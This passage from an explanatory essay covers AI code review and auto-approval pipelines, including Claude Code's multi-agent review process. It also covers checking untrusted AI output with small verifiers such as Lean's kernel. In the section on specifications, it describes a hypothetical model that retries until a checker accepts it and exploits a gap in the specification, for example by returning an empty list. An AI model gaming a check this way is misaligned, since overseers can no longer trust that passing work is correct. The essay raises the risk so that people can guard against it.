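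Companies are also letting software approve changes, not just comment on them. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, now lets its Copilot assistant approve pull requests, according to Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a Meta system that automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and an AI review. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes an extreme case, the "software factory", where nobody writes or reviews the code.

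The team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has published an unusually detailed account. When Anthropic announced its AI reviewer, it said that approving a change was still a human decision. By October 2026, Osmani, Lunt and Wang were describing a process in which some changes need no human approval:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't seen the earlier work reviews the change.
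2. After the author submits the change, automated tests run again on several kinds of computer. Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real.
3. A separate review looks for security problems. The change can't go ahead while either review has an unresolved finding.
4. A classifier judges the risk and asks for approval from no person, one person or two. Changes to certain parts of the code always need a person.
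5. Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and other users receive it gradually. If something goes wrong, the team can switch the change off or undo it.

From June to September, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40 per cent. This is encouraging, though Anthropic sells the product and the figures include only faults that somebody noticed. The total number of undone changes also matters to users. It would have risen by 20 per cent if accepted changes had exactly doubled and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40 per cent.

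The last step matters because it lets the team tolerate some mistakes in a program it can repair within hours. An aircraft manufacturer can't release flight software gradually and watch for mistakes. *I still care about the code* recommends judging each use by how likely a mistake is, how much harm it could do and whether anyone would detect it. Carmakers decide whether to qualify a tool in a similar way.

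Reading code also helps people understand it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the program. This may also be true of other large programs, but if AI reviewers and tests all miss a fault, the people who repair it may be reading that code for the first time.

### An untrusted generator and a small checker

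Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. If someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that the answer is correct, however it was found. People can use AI in the same way for some kinds of work. The model generates an answer, and a small, deterministic program accepts or rejects it.

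CompCert already contains an example that involves no AI. In one of its stages, unproved code chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a proved checker then rejects any choice that would change what the program does. A bug in the unproved code can stop CompCert from compiling a program, but the checker prevents the bug from silently producing incorrect compiled code.

The clearest use with AI is in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A comparatively small part of Lean, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. If a model submits 10,000 proofs of a theorem and 9,999 are invalid, the kernel rejects those 9,999. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to read any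 of the proofs, including the one that passes.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in this way. AI systems have since solved problems that had been open for decades, with proofs checked in Lean.

The kernel is deterministic, so anyone can run it on the same proof and get the same verdict. But people trust it because it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and because they can check its verdicts with separately written programs.

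The same method works for software if someone can state precisely what a program should do. Vando suggests Lean as a possible outside check on a model's code, and Trail of Bits calls for tools that can prove that a model's changes preserve a program's behaviour. The employer's specification might require the program to pay $500 to every employee whose current job began at least a year ago, and nothing to anyone else. The model would write a program and a proof that it does this for every possible staff record. The program that counts Amira's earlier service doesn't meet the specification, so the checker would reject any proof the model offered for it. Unlike a test, the proof also covers the one record in a billion that an attacker might look for.

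Vando objects that writing such a specification amounts to programming again. For some tasks it does, but a specification can be much shorter than the program. A fast method of sorting a list may take dozens of lines of code, while its specification only requires that the result be in order and contain exactly the same items as the original list. Other tasks are much harder to specify. Nobody has a formula for a clear payslip or a convenient menu, so people will have to keep judging these by looking at them. The model may also fail to find a proof even when its program is correct.

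### What people still have to read

A checker establishes only that a program meets its specification. If the person who specified a sorting program required the output to be in order but forgot to require that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, since an empty list is never out of order. A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its program may well find such a loophole, because a program that returns an empty list is easier to write than one that sorts.

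Mathematicians face the same problem with theorems. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistake in the translation could have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean's definitions can also surprise a reader. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, which start at 0, 3 minus 5 equals 0. Suppose a payroll specification uses these numbers and defines net pay as gross pay minus deductions. An employee with $300 of pay and $500 of deductions would then have a net pay of zero, and Lean would accept a proof that the code met the specification even though the accounts omitted the $200 she still owed.

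Anyone who relies on a proof must therefore read the theorem or specification and the definitions it uses. They should also check what the proof assumes, because Lean lets people add assumptions or leave gaps to fill later. Lean can list these. A specification covers only what it mentions, so the proved bonus program could still send everyone's salary to a stranger unless the specification, or the system that runs the program, prevents it.

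Reading ten lines of specification is much less work than reading 1,000 lines of code, but the reader must know what the employer promised its staff. That reader can test the specification on awkward cases such as Amira's before the model writes anything. If Amira's contract counts her earlier service and the specification doesn't, even a program correctly proven to meet the specification will deny her the bonus.
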